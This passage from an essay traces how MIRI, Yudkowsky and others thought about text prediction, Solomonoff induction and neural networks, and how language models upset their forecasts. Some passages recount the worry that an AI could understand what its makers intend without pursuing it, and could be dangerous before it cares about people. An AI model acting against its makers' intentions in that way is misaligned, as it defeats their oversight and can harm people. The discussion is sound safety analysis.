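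Other commenters objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is harder than being a human. They argued that being human has no upper limit on performance either, since more intelligent people do it better. Human brains also predict, and predicting the signals from a retina perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky had compared how well humans actually perform with near-perfect prediction of text. He agreed that predicting text would not be the harder task if both were done perfectly. He had meant only that human-level ability would not be enough to predict text perfectly, and his critics accept this.

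The retina objection matters more for the forecast than for the original dispute. If predicting camera images also has no ceiling, the lack of a ceiling is no reason to prefer text. The case for text then has to be about what a machine learns while its predictions are still far from perfect.

In his last line, Yudkowsky also denies that GPTs are "simulators", the term Janus had proposed in 2022. On Janus's account, a trained model resembles a set of physical laws for text. Given an opening, it produces a probable continuation, and the people who speak in that continuation are distinct from the model, as a storm is distinct from the laws of physics. Yudkowsky thinks this makes the task sound too easy, because much of the difficulty lies in working out who is speaking. He compares the model to an actress who can play a foolish character without being foolish. But Janus had also denied that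 such models are limited to human ability, because a data set taken as a whole can reveal more than its most capable author knew.

The two accounts therefore support the same forecast about ability. Both also imply that learning to predict text can give a model abilities it doesn't show, because a model that accurately continues a mediocre essay will write more mediocre prose, however much it has learned. Developers use the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, partly to bring out such abilities. In 2024, a commenter already thought that the limits of a model trained only on human text no longer had much practical importance, because developers were adding artificial data and other kinds of training.

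In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues against the view that language models don't really think because they merely predict the next token. He replies that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what happens inside it. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. He adds that the brain seems to learn largely by predicting its next sensory input, an idea neuroscientists call predictive coding. A child learns to add partly because adding is the best way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

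His most concrete evidence is a study by Anthropic's researchers of how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this well, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line and compare it with the width. The researchers found that it represents the count as a position along a spiral-like curve in six dimensions and makes the comparison by rotating such curves. Nobody designed this method, and it involves much more than knowing which tokens often follow each other. Counting characters is a narrow skill, so the study shows that prediction can produce real mechanisms but not that it produces general ones.

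The compression results are better evidence of generality, because models that predicted text better also scored higher on tests of other abilities, and Chinchilla could compress images and sound. The third step requires only that human text be adequate for pretraining. It now has stronger support than the earlier steps, though most of that support did not exist in 2014.

### What MIRI expected machines to understand

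In Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone wishes for their mother to get far away from the centre of a burning building, without specifying that she should arrive alive and unhurt. The wish goes to an imaginary device called an Outcome Pump, which changes what happens without understanding anything. Critics often accuse MIRI of having thought that machines would be bad at understanding people, usually citing this parable. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complains that people misrepresent it as a claim about what AI could not understand.

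In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky elaborates by distinguishing what a system believes from what it prefers. The parable concerns how much information someone must put into the preferences, which he guesses is between a hundred and a billion bits. Predicting how people would answer a question about the burning building requires only beliefs. He writes that if someone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could do that, he would have said that it obviously could.

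Documents from the time support his recollection. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein warn that a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended would not necessarily pursue it. They compare it to people who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction and still use contraceptives. They therefore assumed that an advanced machine would understand its makers, and worried that it would not care. In *That Alien Message*, published six years earlier, the humans who study the flickering stars learn to predict and manipulate beings they have never met.

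So MIRI expected a superintelligence to be excellent at language and at understanding people. Whether it expected machines to acquire these abilities before they could do science or engineering is a separate question.

### Which ability would come first

The best evidence from the agenda is its remark that an automated engineer could help with language processing even if its own linguistic abilities "were initially lacking". Soares and Fallenstein added this remark in the revised edition. The first edition says only that intelligent agents would have incentives to improve their tools for vision and language, since these help them deal with the world. Both editions treat language as a tool that an already intelligent machine would want to improve. Neither mentions the possibility that a machine might become intelligent by learning language.

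Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, later acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to reach the language abilities of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before AI could match people at science in general. He called this an update to some of their models of AI. Matthew Barnett quotes him in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) and guesses that MIRI expected machines to understand language only shortly before they reached general intelligence. In an interview the same year, Yudkowsky said that in 2012 he would not have called large language models "the way", and that they had turned out more uncannily semi-human than he could justifiably have predicted.

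Barnett also found a 2010 comment thread in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied "Well said". Such a brief reply is weak evidence of a considered view, but it is consistent with Bensinger's account.

If Yudkowsky meant it, he already accepted most of the third step. If understanding a sentence takes nearly everything a mind can do, then a machine that learned to understand sentences would have acquired nearly all of those abilities. One could conclude that language makes an excellent training task, because a machine can't master it without becoming generally able. One could also conclude that machines will master language late, because they must become generally able first. MIRI's researchers seem to have drawn the second conclusion, while the developers of language models in effect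 bet on the first.

Log-loss falls as a machine gains partial understanding, but the second conclusion can seem right if one thinks of understanding as something a machine either has or lacks. A network that has learned only spelling predicts better than one that has learned nothing, and it improves again when it picks up grammar, then common facts, then some of the reasoning in an argument. A machine can therefore start learning language long before it could fully understand a sentence, and people can use it while its understanding is still incomplete.

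The order in which abilities arrive matters for safety as well as for forecasting. One reader who replied to Yudkowsky described the older worry as a paradox in which a machine has to understand people before it can care about them, but may already be capable enough to kill them by the time it understands them. Language models understood a good deal about people while they were still too weak to be that dangerous, so developers could use that understanding in training. Barnett similarly argues that GPT-4 could state, in a form anyone could read, which outcomes people would consider good, and that MIRI had expected this to be hard. Yudkowsky answers that a machine can predict people's judgements well without sharing them. He may be right, but this doesn't explain why he expected the understanding to arrive so late.

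Yudkowsky gave his own explanation in the 2023 interview. He said that machines were always going to acquire their abilities in some order, but that he had found it much easier to picture the endpoint, when they have all of them, than a time when they have only some. He thought this mistake had been somewhat predictable. A theory of ideal prediction would have encouraged it, because Solomonoff's predictor has no intermediate stage at which it writes fluent English but gets simple sums wrong.

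## Whether neural networks can approximate the ideal predictor

Someone who believed that predicting text demands general ability still needed a machine that could learn to do it with a practical amount of computing power, and Solomonoff's theory did not supply one. In Arbital's dialogue, Blaine admits that the ideal gives no firm recipe for approximating it with limited computing power, and he compares expecting one to expecting to play perfect chess after reading Shannon's paper.

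Blaine also says, in the optimists' favour, that anyone who thinks an intelligent agent can't extract some piece of information from its data is making a claim about which shortcuts to Solomonoff induction are computable. By that standard, someone who doubted in 2015 that a network could learn to reason from text was making such a claim, and nobody yet had the evidence to settle it.

### Penalizing slow programs

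One kind of shortcut gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. Levin search, which Leonid Levin devised, runs all programs side by side and gives each one a share of the computer's time that halves with every extra bit of length. A program of ℓ bits that needs t steps therefore finishes after about 2^ℓ × t steps of the whole search. The base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ t, which Blaine treats as an alternative measure of complexity. Under this measure, doubling a program's running time adds as much complexity as lengthening it by one bit.

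| Program | Length | Running time | Complexity for Solomonoff | Complexity with running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short but slow | 100 bits | 2^20 steps (about a million) | 100 bits | 120 bits |
| Longer but fast | 110 bits | 2^10 steps (about a thousand) | 110 bits | 120 bits |

Solomonoff's rule gives the slow program 1,024 times the weight of the fast one. Adding a penalty for running time makes their weights equal. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies a similar penalty when assigning probabilities to sequences.

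The penalty makes the mixture computable. If one divides each program's weight by its running time, all the programs that need more than T steps together contribute at most 1/T. One can therefore stop after T steps and know how large the remaining error might be, which nobody can know for the original mixture. The method is still far too slow to use. Levin search would need about 2^120 steps to finish either program in the table. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take some 40 billion years, even though 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of code.

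Blaine objects to the penalty rather than the slowness. He complains that it has no justification as a rule of belief and that it gives quantum mechanics a probability of zero (Ashley softens this to "nearly zero"). As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer can't simulate a quantum computer without an exponential slowdown. Each additional qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, roughly doubles the work and so adds about one bit to the penalty. A universe in which people could build a machine with a million qubits would therefore start with a penalty of about a million bits. Blaine compares this to hearing, without any evidence, that the laws of physics consist of about a million separate equations. Someone who accepted the speed prior would have to be almost certain, before seeing any evidence, that the universe does not allow such a machine.

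This objection is reasonable against a standard of belief, but it hardly matters to an engineer. A real predictor can't simulate a million qubits, whatever weight its designer gives to the possibility, and it may not need to. Chemists predict a good deal about proteins without following every quark. A language model can't run a program in a single step if the program needs more calculation than the model performs per token. In this respect a network resembles the variants that Yudkowsky rejected more than the ideal he preferred. Ashley comes close to the practical question when she asks whether a predictor might do better by forgetting most of what it sees. Blaine agrees that this makes sense with limited computing power, then returns to the unlimited case.

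### Yudkowsky's record on neural networks

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a short history of neural networks. It begins with the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957. A perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on the sign of the total. No choice of weights lets it compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed this out in 1969, and research on networks largely stopped for a decade. Networks with more layers can compute "exclusive or", but researchers first needed a way to train them. Backpropagation provided one by calculating how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and developers still use it to train language models.

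Yudkowsky dated backpropagation to 1974 and was astonished that it had taken seventeen years to discover. He wrote that, without knowing the history, he would have guessed a couple of hours, or three days at most. He took the delay as a reason to start early on the theory of safe AI, because even simple mathematics can take decades to discover.

Most of his scorn was for the way people promoted networks. They had presented backpropagation as a revolt against logic, when it was only one way of improving a system by small steps. He also wrote that networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, though he added that this alone did not support any particular conclusion. He acknowledged that backpropagation worked well on a wide class of problems. The network he admired most controlled a robot that learned to run in about a minute. The network had around twenty neurons, each with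 its own equation, and its builders knew how it worked.

The same essay gives an early example of learning from text. Someone at a conference had told Yudkowsky how impressive it was that Google had built an Arabic translator from a huge body of text when nobody on the team spoke Arabic. He replied that this was no more significant than Deep Blue's programmers being poor chess players. His comparison is fair as a point about programmers, but it leaves out what later mattered most, which is that the translator's knowledge of Arabic came from the text. Deep Blue's strength came from search and from chess knowledge that people had built into it.

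By late 2021 there was much stronger evidence. OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked Yudkowsky in a written conversation how far it should count against his views. Yudkowsky considered it some evidence for the position of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. Yudkowsky was not convinced that developers could get human-level performance just by enlarging GPT to 300 trillion parameters (more than 4,000 times as many as the largest Chinchilla) and training it on 10 trillion samples. He said he had specific ideas for building general AI that went beyond "Stack More Layers", but he declined to give them because describing them would do the world a disservice if they were correct and would not support his argument if they were wrong.

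Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, which abilities machines would acquire before general intelligence. Yudkowsky could think of little, and explained that his model of the future rarely let him know such things. He did have a general argument against large networks of the existing kind. If a design has trouble using more computing power, people have a strong incentive to invent a better one, and they will plausibly do so before anyone can scale the old design to general intelligence.

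Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as broad but shallow. Ngo asked him to imagine a successor that could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky replied that a system could do this by paraphrasing arguments it had read, without being able to do science. That remains possible in principle, but GPT-3's successors have produced important mathematics. Reinforcement learning contributed a great deal to this, so the outcome does not cleanly refute his doubts about adding layers alone.

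In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said he had thought that stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to general AI. He said GPT-4 was already past the point he had expected the approach to reach, and he agreed when the interviewer asked whether his intuition had been wrong. In a talk that year, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after zero to two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer.

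People who followed Yudkowsky's writing disagree about how serious his mistake was. Gwern thinks Yudkowsky always accepted that networks could work and objected mainly that nobody would understand them well enough to trust them. On this account, Yudkowsky was wrong about timing, as were Gwern and nearly everyone else who looked at networks in 2008. Even Schmidhuber, who promoted his laboratory's networks tirelessly, could then show little more than wins in handwritten digit recognition contests.

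Jacob Cannell, who criticised Soares in 2015, thinks that Yudkowsky misjudged the whole approach. Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* compares the theory that evolution supplied the brain's many specialised modules with the theory that a simple, general learning method produces them. It treats the unexpectedly rapid success of deep learning as indirect evidence for the second theory. Cannell has since argued that preferring more transparent designs is a poor defence if those designs could never have worked. His own views changed sometime between 2010 and 2014, when he realised that gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a network's parameters, was a reasonable approximation to Bayesian inference. He also came to think that large networks rarely get stuck in bad solutions, a problem that people had assumed was major.

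Gwern's account fits the 2008 essay, which mocks the enthusiasts without claiming that neural networks can't work. It fits Yudkowsky's later statements less well. In 2021 he expected that something other than larger networks would be necessary, and in 2023 he admitted that he had expected the approach to stop yielding gains sooner. He was wrong about what the method could do, as well as when it would do it.

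### What others added to the theory

Legg combined the theory of ideal prediction with the growth of computing power. He forecast that AI would reach human level in the mid-2020s, partly because of the falling cost of computation and partly because discoveries in neuroscience excited him. DeepMind, the company he co-founded, concentrated on reinforcement learning and trained agents to play Atari games and Go. Gwern considers Legg the exception to the general failure to foresee deep learning's progress, but adds that Legg expected engineers to assemble an AI from modules inspired by the brain. Most of that research is now forgotten or abandoned. Legg's date has held up much better than his design, and he did not single out human text in his forecast as the data to learn from.

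In a 2023 lecture, Ilya Sutskever used compression to explain learning from unlabelled data. If a program compresses two collections of data into less space together than separately, it must be using something they have in common. Kolmogorov complexity describes the perfect compressor in this scheme. Sutskever regarded a neural network as a small computer and its training as a search through the programs that this computer could run. Solomonoff's theory has no practical search method, and Sutskever's candidate for one was gradient descent.

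OpenAI tested a version of the idea in 2017. Alec Radford, Rafał Józefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. One of its 4,096 units came to track whether the review was positive or negative, presumably because a reviewer's opinion affects which characters come next. A simple classifier using the network's internal values then correctly judged the tone of 91.8% of sentences from film reviews, compared with a previous best of 90.2%. Tone is a modest but useful concept, and a network that was practical to train had learned it from log-loss alone, which no theorem about ideal prediction could have guaranteed.

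OpenAI then moved to transformers and more varied text. Its first GPT, in 2018, had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later. Ngo visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018 and remembers that Christiano was optimistic about language. Christiano had worked with MIRI's researchers on reflective oracles and knew the same theory they did, and he also worked where people were running these experiments.

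In early 2020 Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI measured how quickly log-loss falls as networks grow. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, doubling a network's size reduced its loss by about 5% over a very wide range of sizes. Later that year Gwern concluded that enlarging a network should keep producing new abilities, because much of what separates a good predictor of text from a better one is knowledge and reasoning. This argument combined Hutter's premise with a measured rate of improvement. A forecaster could use that rate to estimate how much the next tenfold increase in size would reduce the loss, but not which abilities would come with it. MIRI published its second agenda four years before anyone had these measurements.

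### Networks that learn from random programs

None of these results shows that a network approximates Solomonoff's mixture rather than predicting well by other means. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter, Veness and colleagues tried to build such a network. Drawing samples from the mixture is much easier than calculating its predictions, so they generated random programs, ran each for a limited time, and trained networks to predict millions of the outputs.

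The fair coin and the alternating program from the earlier example show why this could work. The coin started with eight times the alternating program's weight, so of 144 sequences drawn from the two, about 128 come from the coin and 16 from the alternating program. All 16 alternating sequences begin with 1010, as do about 8 of the coin's. The next bit is a 1 in all 16 alternating sequences and in about 4 of the coin's 8, which makes 20 out of 24, or 5/6, the same probability that Bayes' rule gave. A network that minimises its log-loss on such data must also assign a probability of 5/6 to a 1 after 1010, even though it is given no information about programs, lengths or weights.

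Li and Teng (2026) give the general result in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If a sufficiently flexible network reaches the lowest possible log-loss on sequences drawn from a mixture, its predictions match the mixture's. When the mixture contains all computable sources with Solomonoff's weights, those predictions are the same as Solomonoff induction's. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence just by reading it, which researchers call in-context learning. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had complained that a network would take as long to learn a changed rule as it took to learn the original. In-context learning removes much of that limitation.

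The networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs could also predict sequences from simpler sources that they had not been trained on. In some of these sequences, the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols, while others follow a formal grammar. Peter Bloem obtained similar results in 2025 and found that they improved with model size. When he continued the training on real data, networks that had started with random computations learned faster and generalised better than networks that had not. One would hope for this kind of transfer from a universal method.

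In 2025 a theoretical computer scientist asked the reverse question, whether models trained on human text could predict the output of random programs. The test used 10,000 binary sequences and the GPT-2 family of models, with no special training for the task. It compared them with a transformer trained on random programs and with context-tree models of the kind Veness and colleagues had used in their small AIXI.

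| Predictor | Training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised transformer | Random programs, for 52,000 steps | Best, but not by much |
| GPT-2 models of several sizes | Human text | Close behind; larger models not consistently better |
| Context-tree models | 10,000 other sequences from random programs | Much worse |

It is surprising that GPT-2 did well, since strings of binary digits are a tiny part of human writing. But if learning to predict text brings a network steadily closer to Solomonoff's ideal, the larger models should have done better throughout, and they had at most a slight advantage on long sequences. The specialised transformer was also a weak baseline, because it was trained for fewer than the 500,000 steps that DeepMind's researchers used for theirs. The project took a week, and afterwards its author was unsure whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction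 or do something else that happens to work on these sequences.

Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei made a stronger claim in 2025. They argued mathematically that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs and that the model's next-token predictions approximate his induction. They therefore suggested that the few worked examples given to a model before a question should be ones the model predicts poorly. On several text-classification tasks, this worked better than picking easy examples, particularly for smaller models. The suggestion seems useful, but its success is weak evidence for the theory, because many other accounts of learning also imply that surprising examples teach more.

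### How much of the guarantee survives

A network never reaches the lowest possible loss exactly, so Li and Teng considered one whose expected total log-loss is at most η bits higher than the ideal mixture's. The extra squared error in its predictions, averaged over all sources in proportion to their weights, is at most a constant times η. But for a particular source with weight w, the extra error can be as large as a constant times η/w, which doubles with every additional bit of the source's complexity under Solomonoff's weights.

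The proof makes the predictor worse only on sequences that are unlikely under the mixture. For example, if an opening has a probability of one in a million under the mixture, the predictor can be altered to treat the 10,000 bits after it as coin tosses. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening occurs in only one sequence in a million, so the expected loss rises by no more than 0.01 bits. But when the opening does occur, the next 10,000 predictions are worthless.

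Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, a network with an excellent average loss can fail completely on some rare patterns. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do so well on broad tests but sometimes badly on unusual tasks. They also calculate that if no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the average error is of the order of log C + Cη. This gives developers a reason to add training examples for important tasks that are rare in ordinary text.

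Taylor and colleagues wanted a guarantee about worst-case performance, but a company can build a useful product with a model that predicts well on average, over the kinds of text its customers are likely to produce. That weaker standard was the relevant one for forecasting.

### Why a trained network would prefer simple patterns

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that no data can force a learner to generalise well, because many patterns always fit, as they did with Legg's odd numbers. The experiments with random programs do not resolve this problem. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Of the 19^16 functions that fit, exactly as many map 0 to 9 as map 0 to 0. Experience with earlier functions does not help by itself, because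 generalising from old problems to new ones is another problem of the same kind.

A network trained on random programs must also have had some useful bias before training began, because it performs well on sequences it has never seen. Whether neural networks resemble Solomonoff's mixture therefore depends largely on whether they start out with a bias toward short programs.

There is an attractive argument that neural networks can approximate the ideal predictor. Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss a version of it, which Lucius had presented in a talk, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* One can imagine all programs of exactly 20 bits, run on a computer that ignores any bits after the end of the instructions. A rule that takes 5 bits to write leaves 15 bits free, so 2^15 of the programs, or one in 32, carry it out. A rule that takes 15 bits leaves only 5 free, so one program in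 32,768 carries it out. Choosing a program at random therefore favours simple rules by exactly the same factor as Solomonoff's weights.

Neural networks may also favor simple patterns. If a simple pattern needs only some of a network's parameters, the others can take many values without changing the answers, so a large share of the possible settings produce that pattern. Training only has to find a setting that fits the data, and most of the settings that fit will produce simple patterns. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible settings compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. They add that a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program, and that nobody has shown whether the preference extends to all short programs.

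Kaarel and Dmitry object that developers find settings by gradient descent, not by choosing at random. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which must reduce the loss, so it can find a simple solution only if a path of improvements leads there from its starting point. Kaarel compares this to evolution, which also works by small changes and has great difficulty inventing the wheel, although the wheel is a simple idea.

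Their main example is parity, which extends the "exclusive or" function that the perceptron could not learn. A network receives 100 bits and must output whether the number of ones in some secret subset of them is odd. The rule takes at most about 100 bits to specify, and someone who thinks to use linear algebra can usually find the subset from slightly more than 100 examples. But a guessed subset that is wrong about one bit gives the right answer only half the time, the same as a subset that is wrong about every bit. Getting closer to the right subset therefore doesn't reduce the error, so gradient descent has no signal to follow. Dmitry notes that a network that had already acquired some language and logic might solve the problem indirectly.

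Lucius accepted that what gradient descent can find matters a great deal, and described his slides as a simplified first story. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also supports the objection. It proves that there are training objectives for transformers whose best solution compresses any data almost optimally as the network grows. On a small test problem, one such objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods starting from random parameters failed to find it.

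Gradient descent learns human text much more easily than it learns parity. Partial understanding of text already lowers the loss, so some small improvement is usually available. Solomonoff's mixture doesn't need to learn in small steps, because it includes every program from the start, and a parity rule is no harder for it than any other rule of the same length. The fact that networks can learn text step by step may be the main reason pretraining works, but someone who thought only about the ideal predictor would have had no reason to ask which patterns a network could learn this way.

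Lucius also describes coming to deep learning from the theory. The great mystery had seemed to be how any practical method could pick, from the countless hypotheses that fit the old data, one that would also fit new data. When he heard that computers could now learn, he watched an explanatory video repeatedly, looking for the trick, and did not find it. He had the impression that Yudkowsky, and probably MIRI in general, thought about the problem in a similar way. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with Yudkowsky's remark in 2021 that he had ideas beyond stacking layers. People who thought an insight was still missing would tend to discount deep learning, because it did not seem to contain one.

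### What the comparison with the ideal leaves open

How close a language model comes to the ideal also depends on what information the ideal predictor starts with. Ebtekar and colleagues give it access to a store of existing information, and they measure program length relative to that store. Someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, for example, needs only the title to specify the whole text. The researchers prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can beat this version only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the store lacks. An ideal predictor with access to a library would thus avoid most of the huge handicap that the original version may have on short sequences. It is also a fairer comparison for a language model, which is trained on a large part of the internet before it predicts a new document.

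Putnam's argument still rules out any computable predictor that matches the ideal on every pattern, but Ebtekar and colleagues think there is evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position. The digits of π illustrate the difference between Shannon's kind of compression and Solomonoff's. A predictor that looks only at how often digits and groups of digits occur finds nothing useful and keeps losing about 3.3 bits on every digit. Solomonoff's mixture soon finds the short program that generates the digits and then loses almost nothing.

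A language model that must name the millionth digit of π in a single step falls on Shannon's side of this distinction. If it has room to reason or can run code, it can write a program to compute the digit and read off the answer. The title also states that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", but developers already let models write and run programs, and use the models in AI research. Whether a language model counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction therefore depends partly on whether one means the network alone or the whole system it runs in.

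It is also unclear how much of the transformer's design anyone could have derived from the task of predicting language. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with unlimited computation to search for good predictors, perhaps even Plato could have discovered it. They leave open how much of its structure follows from the task and how much is a historical accident. Engineers at Google found it in 2017 while trying to improve machine translation.
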